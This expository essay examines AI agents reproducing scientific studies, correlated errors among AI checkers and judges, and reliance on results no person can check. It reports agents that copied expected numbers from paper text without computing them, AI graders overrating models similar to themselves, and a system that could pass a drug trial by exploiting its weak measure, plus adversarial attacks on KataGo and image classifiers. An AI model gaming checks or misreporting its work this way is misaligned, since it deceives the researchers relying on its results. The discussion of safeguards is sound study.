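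Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of these studies. The agent agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of them, and the human analysts in 83%. This doesn't show that the agent is a better analyst, because it was told to test the paper's claim, while the humans were free to choose their own approach. The agent's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. An agent that stays close to the authors' approach will agree with them more often, including when they are wrong.

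In machine learning, the experiments are computations, so an agent can repeat a whole study from its written description. This is much harder than rerunning code. On PaperBench, an early test of this ability, the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. In 2025 the best models scored under 20% on ReplicationBench, a similar test that uses astrophysics papers. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 newer tasks in which an agent has to recreate a figure it hasn't seen. The company's own agent, Faraday, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, neither of which got full marks. As late as October 2026, 黄 reported in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that ten models had done badly on another test, PaperBenchX.

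### What a matching number rules out

If an agent reruns the authors' code and gets the published number, the authors didn't mistype it or copy it from an older version of the analysis. But the rerun repeats any mistake in the code. The organisers of the Institute for Replication's trial had reproduced all the selected results beforehand, yet every event included papers with known coding errors.

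A match is stronger evidence if the agent wrote new code, because to reproduce a wrong result it would usually have to make the same mistake as the original code independently. In one of Kohler and colleagues' papers, 200 stood for Democrats in the data, but the paper didn't mention this. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200. If the original code had used 100 by mistake, rerunning it would have repeated the error, while the second agent's version would have exposed it.

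The same example shows why a mismatch is hard to interpret. The first agent got a different answer even though the authors' only mistake was leaving out a detail. Kohler and colleagues used AI to trace the causes of mismatches and found that the most common was vague description in the papers. People who audited these explanations confirmed only 33 of 49, so the exact share of mismatches due to each cause is uncertain. Agents are also inconsistent. When two of them repeated their own work, between a quarter and a third of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

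Neither kind of match shows that the data are sound. The averages in Ariely and Wertenbroch's deadline experiment reproduced despite the suspected tampering.

Genuine data and correct code can also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose researchers study 2,000 patients with pneumonia, half of whom took a new drug. Doctors gave it mostly to patients who were mildly ill.

| | Deaths among patients who took the drug | Deaths among the others |
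|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 54 of 900 (6%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Severe cases | 30 of 100 (30%) | 175 of 700 (25%) |
| All cases | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

Researchers compare overall death rates among patients who did and didn't take a drug, and conclude that it cuts deaths by more than half. An agent reruns their script and gets the paper's figures, 8.4% with the drug and 19% without it. A second agent writes its own script and gets the same result. But among equally ill patients, those who took the drug died more often. The drug looks good overall only because 90% of the people who took it had mild cases, compared with 30% of the others.

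An agent can find the problem by trying other analyses, but only if the hospital recorded how ill the patients were. Another hospital could even replicate the false result with new patients if its doctors also preferred to give the drug to milder cases. To find out whether the drug works, researchers would have to assign it at random.

### Testing hundreds of analyses at once

Agents can try far more alternative analyses than a human team has time for. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents do this for 324 papers based on natural experiments, events such as a rule change that affects some companies and not others. The median paper involved 26 choices, such as which companies to include and how to define the outcome. For each paper, one agent rated the options and picked the four to eight most important choices. Other agents then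 ran every combination of the acceptable options, typically 192 analyses.

On average, only 25% of the analyses supported the published claim, meaning the effect had the right sign and a p-value below 0.10. The effect had the right sign in 68% of the analyses, whatever the p-value. A single choice decided the result for 16% of the claims, which held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in at most a tenth under another.

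These results don't show that three-quarters of the findings are false. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild the rest from databases, sometimes using different data. They reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Average support was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others. Gao and Xiao also point out that a real effect can lose statistical significance when an alternative analysis adds noise.

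Human teams have found published results more robust than this. In the 110 economics and political science articles that Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues tested, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. But those articles came from journals that require data and code, and the teams didn't try every combination of analysis choices, so part of the difference probably comes from the method rather than the papers.

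Schwartz and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a single unit of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, this changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate close to zero can easily double, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the articles reached the wrong conclusion, but the test gives a referee something specific to check.

### Could cheap reproduction make science better checked than before?

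Most published analyses have never been rerun. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) explains that the work takes a long time, is hard to publish and can hurt a researcher's career because colleagues don't consider it original. It is also expensive. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per study at leading economics journals. Holtdirk and colleagues limited each run of their agent to $5, so five runs cost at most $25, not counting the time people spent preparing the studies.

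At that price, a journal could test every quantitative paper before publication. The agents would miss some errors, but most papers would otherwise not be rerun. Authors could also use the agents to check whether their materials are usable. In the *Psychological Science* project, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio found that 87.5% of packages with clear instructions were fully reproducible from the final dataset, compared with about half of the rest. Part of that difference may be because careful authors write clearer instructions, but an agent that gets stuck can at least point out what is missing.

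Research done by AI could be easier to reproduce than research done by people, because AI can keep detailed records that most human authors would not have the patience to keep. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

Missing data limit these gains much more than the agents' abilities do. Of Xu and Yang's 384 papers, 133 had no accessible replication package, and only 14 of the others were not fully reproduced. A perfect agent could therefore add at most 14 papers. Better sharing could add up to 133, and a larger proportion in fields that share less.

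Agents may also match a study's published results when they shouldn't. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this every time when they didn't have the paper, but Claude Code recognised it only 63% of the time when it did, and otherwise tended to take the expected numbers from the text.

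The researchers then told the agents to explore reasonable alternatives and choose results close to the published ones. Codex's success rate on the impossible tasks fell from 90% with the paper alone to 60% with this instruction added. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than with the paper alone, so for that agent the harm seems to come from seeing the answers. Holtdirk and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether they asked their agent to be supportive or sceptical.

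Such failures are fairly easy to guard against. Kohler and colleagues hid the published results and searched the agents' code for numbers that didn't come from a calculation. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent must first reproduce the main result to within 15%, and the agent's own report of success isn't enough. Gao and Xiao set the method for judging significance before any agent ran an alternative analysis.

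It is harder to stop authors from misusing the same tools. A researcher can have an agent try hundreds of analyses, then publish only the one that gives the desired result, along with code that reproduces it. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) proposes logging the whole search and testing the chosen method on data that the agent didn't use. The log helps only if the author can't run an earlier search in private, so testing on unused data is the better protection.

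Reproducing studies with AI also creates work for people. Schwartz and colleagues' system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of its 4,452 articles, or 78%. A discrepancy could be anywhere in the article or its appendix, and many may not affect the main finding, but somebody has to decide which ones do. At one hour per article, that would take a full-time checker nearly two years.

Even with these limits, the hopeful argument is convincing for quantitative papers that come with data and code. Very few of them got this much scrutiny before, and an agent that finds a real error in one paper in twenty would be worth $25 a paper. The argument is much weaker for science as a whole, because many false findings come from chance or poor design and will still reproduce. Rerunning the original code would probably have caught few of the claims that failed to replicate in SCORE.

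Some fields get new data without running new experiments. Stock markets, for example, produce data every day. Schwartz and colleagues describe work by Muravyev, who used AI to reproduce the main results of 1,328 finance articles and then tested 1,005 of them on data from after the original studies ended. Psychologists have to recruit new participants and cell biologists have to grow new cells, so in those fields cheap reproduction would help most by showing which findings are sound enough to justify the expense of a new experiment.

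## Does AI checking AI count as an independent check?

One language model may write a paper, another may referee it, and a third may rerun the analysis. If all three have learned the same wrong formula, the mistake will pass both checks. Correlated error is the tendency of two checkers to miss the same mistakes. It can make the second check much less useful than it seems, even when each checker is good.

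### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose some papers contain 100 errors, and checkers A and B each miss 20 of them. If their misses are independent, B misses 20% of the errors that A missed, and 4 errors get past both. If B misses 60% of the errors that A missed, 12 get past both. B alone still finds 80 of the 100 errors, but the pair misses three times as many as before.

More checkers may not help much if they all miss some of the same errors. Suppose no model can detect 10 of the 100 errors, and each model also misses 10 of the other 90 at random. One model misses 20 errors, two together miss about 11, three miss about 10.1, and even a thousand would still miss 10.

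When two checkers tend to miss the same errors, they also look more thorough than they are. One way to estimate how many errors remain is to compare the checkers' lists, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. In the example where 12 errors get past both, A and B each find 80, and 72 of these are on both lists. B found 90% of the errors on A's list, so if B found the same share of all errors, the total would be about 89. A and B found 88 between them, so this method estimates that about one error is left, when there are actually 12.

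### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. This works as well as its supporters hoped only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

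Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a short acceptance test, the researchers ran all the programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened only about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed.

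Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults. Those that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is 0° when that point is at the end of the line and 180° when it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch individual slips but leave common misconceptions behind. The errors left in a paper that has passed several checks may likewise be mostly ones that are easy for everyone to miss.

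Supporters of the method criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The study had examined one fairly small program and concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents from several companies. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs written by different agents and in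 different programming languages often failed on exactly the same cases.

Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across every possible set of three programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst set of three failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake when only one of the three programs makes it, but not when two of them share it.

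### How often are different models wrong together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap above the random rate is to be expected, because many questions have one wrong option that almost everybody finds tempting. But the overlap was larger between models from the same company, and between highly accurate models even when they came from different companies.

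Good models often agree simply because both are right, so researchers have to correct for this when testing whether overlap grows with capability. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match 82% of the time by chance. If they actually match 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this measure that also considers which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

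Later studies have measured how correlated errors affect panels of models. Suppose the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the judges are always wrong on the same questions. The panel then carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes made little difference.

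*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs of AI answers in which the better answer was already labelled.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
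| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three most accurate models came from three different companies, but their combined vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the three were on average. Combining all eleven models gave the most independent evidence but a slightly less accurate vote, because a model can be independent of the others and still be inaccurate.

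Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, the models answer those items correctly, and they otherwise err independently. If each model appears to be 92% accurate, the models' apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.48, even though their real mistakes are independent. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation among their open-model judges, but those judges were wrong so often that some bad labels hardly mattered. It is therefore well established that models share errors, but less certain how much the overlap grows as they improve. The coding experiment is clearer evidence of real shared mistakes, because using the wrong circle is a geometric error.

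### Do models favour work like their own?

Goel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models rated their own answers too highly. Having a different model do the grading is an obvious remedy, so they tested whether models also favour answers from models similar to themselves. Nine models graded answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

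An AI grader can overrate another model without anything like loyalty, because it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, particularly models from the same company. The graders also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers differed. A model that helps to write a paper and then referees it is therefore most likely to miss its own errors.

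A panel of AI graders doesn't reliably provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an automated judge called Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median grade from three leading language models was the same wrong grade.

### People share mistakes too

If shared training disqualified a checker, science would have few acceptable referees, because human referees also read the same textbooks, train in the same laboratories and learn to leave the same assumptions unquestioned. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment were people, and their errors overlapped badly.

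But people's judgments do seem to overlap less than those of current models. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favours people, because the study treated the majority choice of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so any mistake most of them shared was counted as correct.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The researchers also compared each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another. The two criticisms made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AIs, 3% when both were people, and 5% when one was a person and the other an AI.

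The gap looks larger than it is because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging about four points while the human reviews averaged about nine. If two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of points match, or 25%, but if they make the same nine points, only 9 of 81 match, or 11%. Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers came much closer to complete agreement with each other than the people did.

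Referees can also disagree because they are careless, so low overlap isn't always good. Baumann and colleagues found that AI referees agreed with each other more than with people. In the same sample, human referees' scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other, and some of that disagreement must be noise.

The strongest case is for using human and AI reviewers together. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms in the *Nature* study were not made by any human referee, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. Replacing one of three human referees with an AI would reduce the diversity of criticisms only slightly. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that the human referees had made, and they shared weaknesses, such as a poor grasp of subfield-specific methods.

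### What makes a second check more independent?

The easiest remedy is to use a model from another company, which helps somewhat because different models missed different errors in Litvak's test. This works best if an editor follows up a warning from any model rather than taking a vote, though the editor must then also deal with every model's false alarms.

However, choosing a checker from a different company does little to guarantee independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining the same model is a poor substitute for using a new one. Shared training data is a plausible cause. If so, a model trained on different data would be a better second checker, but these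 experiments don't identify the cause. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to make its errors independent.

Changing the method of checking is more promising. If a paper reports that 17 of 243 patients, or 9%, had a side effect, a model may miss the mistake, but a program that divides 17 by 243 will get 7%. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without tools such as Python. In astrophysics papers, it found 79% of the planted numerical errors without tools and 91% with them. For mathematical errors, the figures were 55% and 71%. Tools brought no clear gain in machine-learning papers, which had fewer calculations to check. The model still chose which calculations to run, so it could miss an error in a number that looked plausible.

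Ding and colleagues rank kinds of evidence by how little they depend on a model's opinion. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests a computer can run and physical measurements, and a model's judgement comes last. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a whole cycle of research by themselves, only one checked its results against an outside standard as it went, and that system predates language-model agents.

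Even the best of these checks can depend on a shared assumption. If the same model writes a formal statement and compares it with the paper, it can misread the theorem both times, and Lean's kernel can't detect this. The A-Lab's software likewise misread real measurements because it assumed the crystals were ordered.

### Planting errors to find out what a checker misses

Comparing two checkers' lists can't reveal an error that both missed, but a journal can count the shared misses among errors it planted itself. Suppose it plants 50 errors, and each of two AI referees misses 10. The journal would expect two shared misses if the referees erred independently, and six if the second missed 60% of the errors the first missed. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share.

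Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors per copy, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. They also varied how obvious the errors were, since a checker that finds every blatant error may still miss subtle ones.

Small tests give imprecise results. A checker that finds all 50 planted errors could still have a miss rate of nearly 6%. More seriously, planted errors test a checker only on the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, and a model that plants them may leave out the ones every model misses. Journals could reduce this problem by also testing checkers on errors found in other ways, such as through a failed experiment or a human reader's complaint.

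### Are people still independent if they use the same AI?

A human referee is a less independent check if they rely on the same model as everyone else. Suppose two referees and an AI system each miss 20% of errors, all independently. Each referee then starts accepting the AI's verdict on a random half of the points they check. Each still misses 20%, so neither seems worse. But both rely on the AI for a quarter of the errors, and they miss the same ones there. Together they now miss 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8% of errors, up from 4%.

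This is a realistic worry, since nearly all the referees whom ICML allowed to use a language model said they had. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn against letting a few AI companies supply most reviewing tools. If many journals used one system, the same kind of error could get past all of them, and an author who learned to exploit a weakness at one journal could exploit it at the others.

Referees can keep more of their independence by writing down their own judgement of a paper before they consult a model. The Brazilian replication project took a similar precaution when it withheld the original results from its laboratories. If an AI report doesn't mention that the control group is too small, a referee who starts from the report may never look at the control group, but one who has already noted the problem can still learn from the report. Reading the paper first takes longer, so a journal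 that wants independent referees must give them more time.

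## Is it reasonable to rely on a result that no person can check?

A referee can form an independent judgement only of a paper that a person can follow. AI systems also produce results that nobody can follow, and people then have to decide whether to rely on them anyway. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Scientists reasonably rely on colleagues whose work they can't assess.
2. This is reasonable because they have good evidence that their colleagues are reliable.
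3. People can have equally good evidence that an AI system is reliable, and the system may make fewer mistakes than a colleague would.
4. It can therefore be reasonable to rely on the system's results, including those that no person can check.

The argument works best when people can test the result itself, as a laboratory can with one of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* considers a harder case, in which people can't understand the output itself, and mentions AI-designed computer chips that are too complex for engineers to understand. People can still test whether such a chip computes correctly, so the difficult results are those that nobody can follow or test.

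### Relying on colleagues

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, points out that people believe many things without having the evidence themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. A patient who believes a cardiologist's diagnosis has good reasons to think that the cardiologist has good reasons for it, though the patient may be unable to do the tests, judge their quality or even understand them.

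Hardwig argues that the patient's belief is still rational. If it weren't, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. A patient who insisted on making the diagnosis alone would probably get it wrong. Asking other doctors about the cardiologist is sensible, but the patient then depends on those doctors.

Scientists also rely on results they cannot check outside their own specialities. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* gives the example of a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson that had 5,154 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole result.

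So the first step of the argument is sound, but Hardwig adds the condition that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The patient's chain ends with a cardiologist who has read the test results. If no person can check an AI system's result, the chain ends with the system. People may have evidence that the system is usually right, but Hardwig would count this as evidence about the source, not the claim. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) disputes the idea that people who depend on experts have no evidence of their own.

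A chain can end with a device, whichever side of that dispute is right. A nurse who reads 39°C on a thermometer has no other evidence of the exact temperature, but is right to rely on the thermometer if somebody has calibrated it. People disagree about whether somebody must also understand how the device works.

### Does anybody have to understand the system?

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the common view among philosophers of science that scientists have to trust their colleagues because they can't double-check everything their colleagues do. Hardwig wrote in 1991 that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted them, while a broken thermometer only disappoints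 its user. People can therefore trust only someone who can answer for their actions. Scientists have grounds for this trust because they train each other, review each other's work and keep records that others can examine.

Ordinary instruments fit this view. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who doesn't understand how a microscope works trusts its designers. Many AI systems don't fit, according to Koskinen, because their computations are too fast and complex for anyone to grasp, including their developers. Scientists then depend on something that can't take responsibility, and no person understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it.

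Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent, with the scientist responsible for both. But the scientist couldn't notice when the system went subtly wrong. Researchers once printed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would probably notice a classifier mistaking a seagull for a toaster, but might miss a less absurd mistake.

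Human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen argues that scientists don't accept what goes on in somebody's head as a justification. A mathematician may get an idea in a dream but still has to produce a proof that others can examine. A claim from an opaque AI system may have no such public justification. Koskinen agrees with Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that opacity does no harm if the AI only suggests a hypothesis and people justify it separately. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science can depend on opaque AI, not that such AI is unreliable or that scientists should stop using it.

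In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) replies that this dependence poses no new problem. Nobody understands everything that AlphaFold2's network learned in training, but scientists can still be justified in relying on it, provided trustworthy researchers have convincingly established by testing that it is reliable in the context where people use it. On this account, scientists still have to trust the testers, but the testers don't need to understand the network.

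AlphaFold had an unusually good test, a blind competition called CASP. Research groups have predicted protein structures for it every two years since 1994, according to *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023). They compare their predictions with structures found by experiment only afterwards, so nobody can adjust a prediction to match the answer.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists need to trust each other. A baseball manager picks the hitters most likely to succeed without assuming that any of them will, since even the best miss far more often than they hit. A lost hiker may follow directions from someone who sounds unsure, then ask again when another person comes along. Machery's account assumes that the person giving directions is at least trying to get them right, which is hard to establish for an AI system. But it is still sensible to treat an AI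 system's result as the hiker treats the directions, acting on it if there is nothing better and continuing to look for ways to test it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also argues against demanding full transparency from AI before relying on it, since that may be an unusually high standard.

Ortmann's argument about AlphaFold is more convincing than Koskinen's, because scientists have often tested AlphaFold's predictions against real proteins. But Ortmann's conditions are hard to meet for results that nobody can test. Even trustworthy researchers can't directly measure how often such results are right. They have to infer it from the system's performance on other results, and if that inference is weak, Koskinen's demand for a public justification is much harder to dismiss.

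Better testing also doesn't settle who is responsible when a result turns out to be wrong. *Foundation models for research* (2025) recommends using the word "trust" only for people and their organisations, and "reliance" for AI models, to keep clear who must answer for a mistake. A laboratory can be responsible for using a system even if nobody there can explain the system's error.

### What a record of success shows

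Suppose people have checked 300 of an AI system's results and found no errors. If the system's true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.99%, and lower when p is higher, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so it would be about 10% after 30 checks with no errors and 0.1% after 3,000.

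An error rate below 1% would be much better than the human record in many fields, but the risk still accumulates when results build on each other. If a project depends on 50 results and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The checkers may also have missed errors. If they catch only 60% of errors, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7% instead of 1%.

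*The epistemic cost of opacity* raises a different objection, that a doctor may have good evidence that an opaque AI system is reliable and still not know that a particular diagnosis is correct. From the doctor's perspective, the diagnosis could easily be false, so if it is right, the doctor has been lucky. The paper may be right about knowledge, but people often act reasonably without it. For example, it is reasonable to take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, even though you don't know that it will rain.

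The more serious problem is that the 1% limit applies only to results like those that people checked. Results that nobody can check may differ systematically, often because whatever makes them hard to check also makes them easy to get wrong. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step of an argument. An argument of 20 steps will contain a mistake 0.2% of the time, and one of 5,000 steps 39% of the time. If people check 300 of the short arguments, there is a 55% chance that they will find no mistakes, even though the system gets about two in five of the long ones wrong.

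Training can add to the difference in reliability between results people can check and results they can't. When developers can't tell which answers are correct, they may end up rewarding answers that merely look right. They also fix the kinds of mistakes that people find, but mistakes in results that nobody can check go unnoticed.

Scientists may also know too little about a new subject to notice when a result is strange. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that scientists can use generative AI reliably when they have established knowledge of their subject, because that knowledge lets them filter the AI's output. Without it, reliable use may be impossible.

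People can sometimes safely rely on a track record in cases that nobody has checked. A calculator that correctly multiplies four-digit numbers will almost certainly multiply eight-digit numbers correctly if they fit in its memory, because people know that it uses the same procedure for both. Lean's kernel likewise applies the same rules to millions of lines as it does to ten. People don't understand the unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they understand the kernel that checked it, so the proof deserves much more confidence than an equally long argument that an AI system wrote in ordinary prose.

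Researchers can at least measure how an opaque system's error rate changes as problems get harder. If it makes no errors on 100 easy problems, two on 100 harder ones and nine on the 100 hardest that people can check, they have no reason to expect an error rate near zero on even harder problems. They can also record results that nobody can check yet and test them once new experiments or methods allow it. CASP does something like this with protein structures. These tests leave out results that never become checkable, but they show whether the system stayed accurate on problems whose answers nobody could check at the time.

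People don't always wait for this evidence. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that scientists take AlphaFold's mostly untested predictions at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and experiments come much later. That can be reasonable if the experiments come before patients take the drug. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of using a sign of credibility outside its original context, for purposes it doesn't suit. Citing a system's score on solved problems as a reason to believe its answer to an unsolved one could be another example.

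### Why chess is an easy case

A chess engine may make a rook move that a grandmaster can't understand even after hours of study. The grandmaster can still find out quickly whether the engine is the stronger player by playing against it. If the two were equally strong, the engine would have about a one in a million chance of winning all of the first 20 games that didn't end in a draw.

Few scientific questions are as easy to test as a game-playing engine, because a game ends within hours, the rules stay the same, and losing does no harm. Even then, winning shows only that the engine plays better than its opponent, not that every move was good. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to win, but a scientist often has to rely on a particular result. If a system is right 99 times in 100, the scientist still doesn't know which result is wrong.

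A program can have a long record of wins and still have a weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player of the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. Pelrine used an odd strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. The weakness had not shown up in KataGo's record because its earlier opponents had not played that way.

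### A cancer treatment that nobody understands

In medicine, mistakes do more harm and take longer to appear. Terence Tao gave a public lecture on AI and mathematics at Caltech in October 2026, which he describes in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026). *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment from the lecture. In it, an AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness. The treatment has also passed a phase 3 trial, a large trial in patients that usually compares a new treatment with the existing one, but no person understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it.

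Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome the treatment. They have a strong case, because doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane and colleagues explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. By Duede's distinction, how the AI found the treatment also matters little, because the trial gives a separate justification that people can examine.

A formal proof can establish what happens in a mathematical model of the disease, but not that a patient's body behaves like the model. The certificate therefore adds less support than it seems to, and the case for relying on the result depends mostly on the trial.

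Hullman sees the crux of the example as the possibility that the AI passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If the trial measured how long tumours took to grow on a scan, a system that had searched millions of compounds for one likely to pass might choose a drug that slows this growth without helping anyone live longer. The problem isn't unique to AI, because human drug developers also have reasons to choose a measure that favours their product. But a more powerful search is more likely to find such a weakness.

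A trial can also miss a rare harm. If 600 people take the drug and none of them develops a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 500 cases if 100,000 people later took it. A harm that takes ten years to develop might not appear in the trial.

Even with these doubts, the patient may be right to accept. Suppose she has a 10% chance of surviving five years with ordinary care. The new treatment would raise this to 50% if the trial result is sound and, at worst, lower it to zero if the trial was misleading. She should still take it unless she thinks the trial was more than 80% likely to be misleading, because even a 20% chance of a sound result gives her the same 10% chance of survival as ordinary care (0.2 × 50%).

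A healthy person offered the same drug on the same evidence would need much more assurance, because they have more to lose and less to gain. Suppose they would take it to prevent cancer, and it lowers their risk of death by 0.5 percentage points if the trial was sound but raises it by 2 points if the trial was misleading. The drug is then worth taking only if the chance of a misleading trial is below 20%.

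The critics are therefore right about the patient, but they don't address Hullman's main concern, which is what happens when something goes wrong. If the cancer returns in a third of patients, researchers who know how the drug works can look for changes in the tumours that would stop it from working, while those who know only that it passed a trial have to start almost from nothing. Hullman likewise argues that if a paper's authors can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when one fails.

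### Two reasons for wanting people to understand

Hullman defends understanding mainly because people need it to find and fix errors. People can also value understanding for its own sake. Someone may want to know why the sky is blue even if they have no use for the answer. These two reasons for valuing understanding have different consequences for relying on AI.

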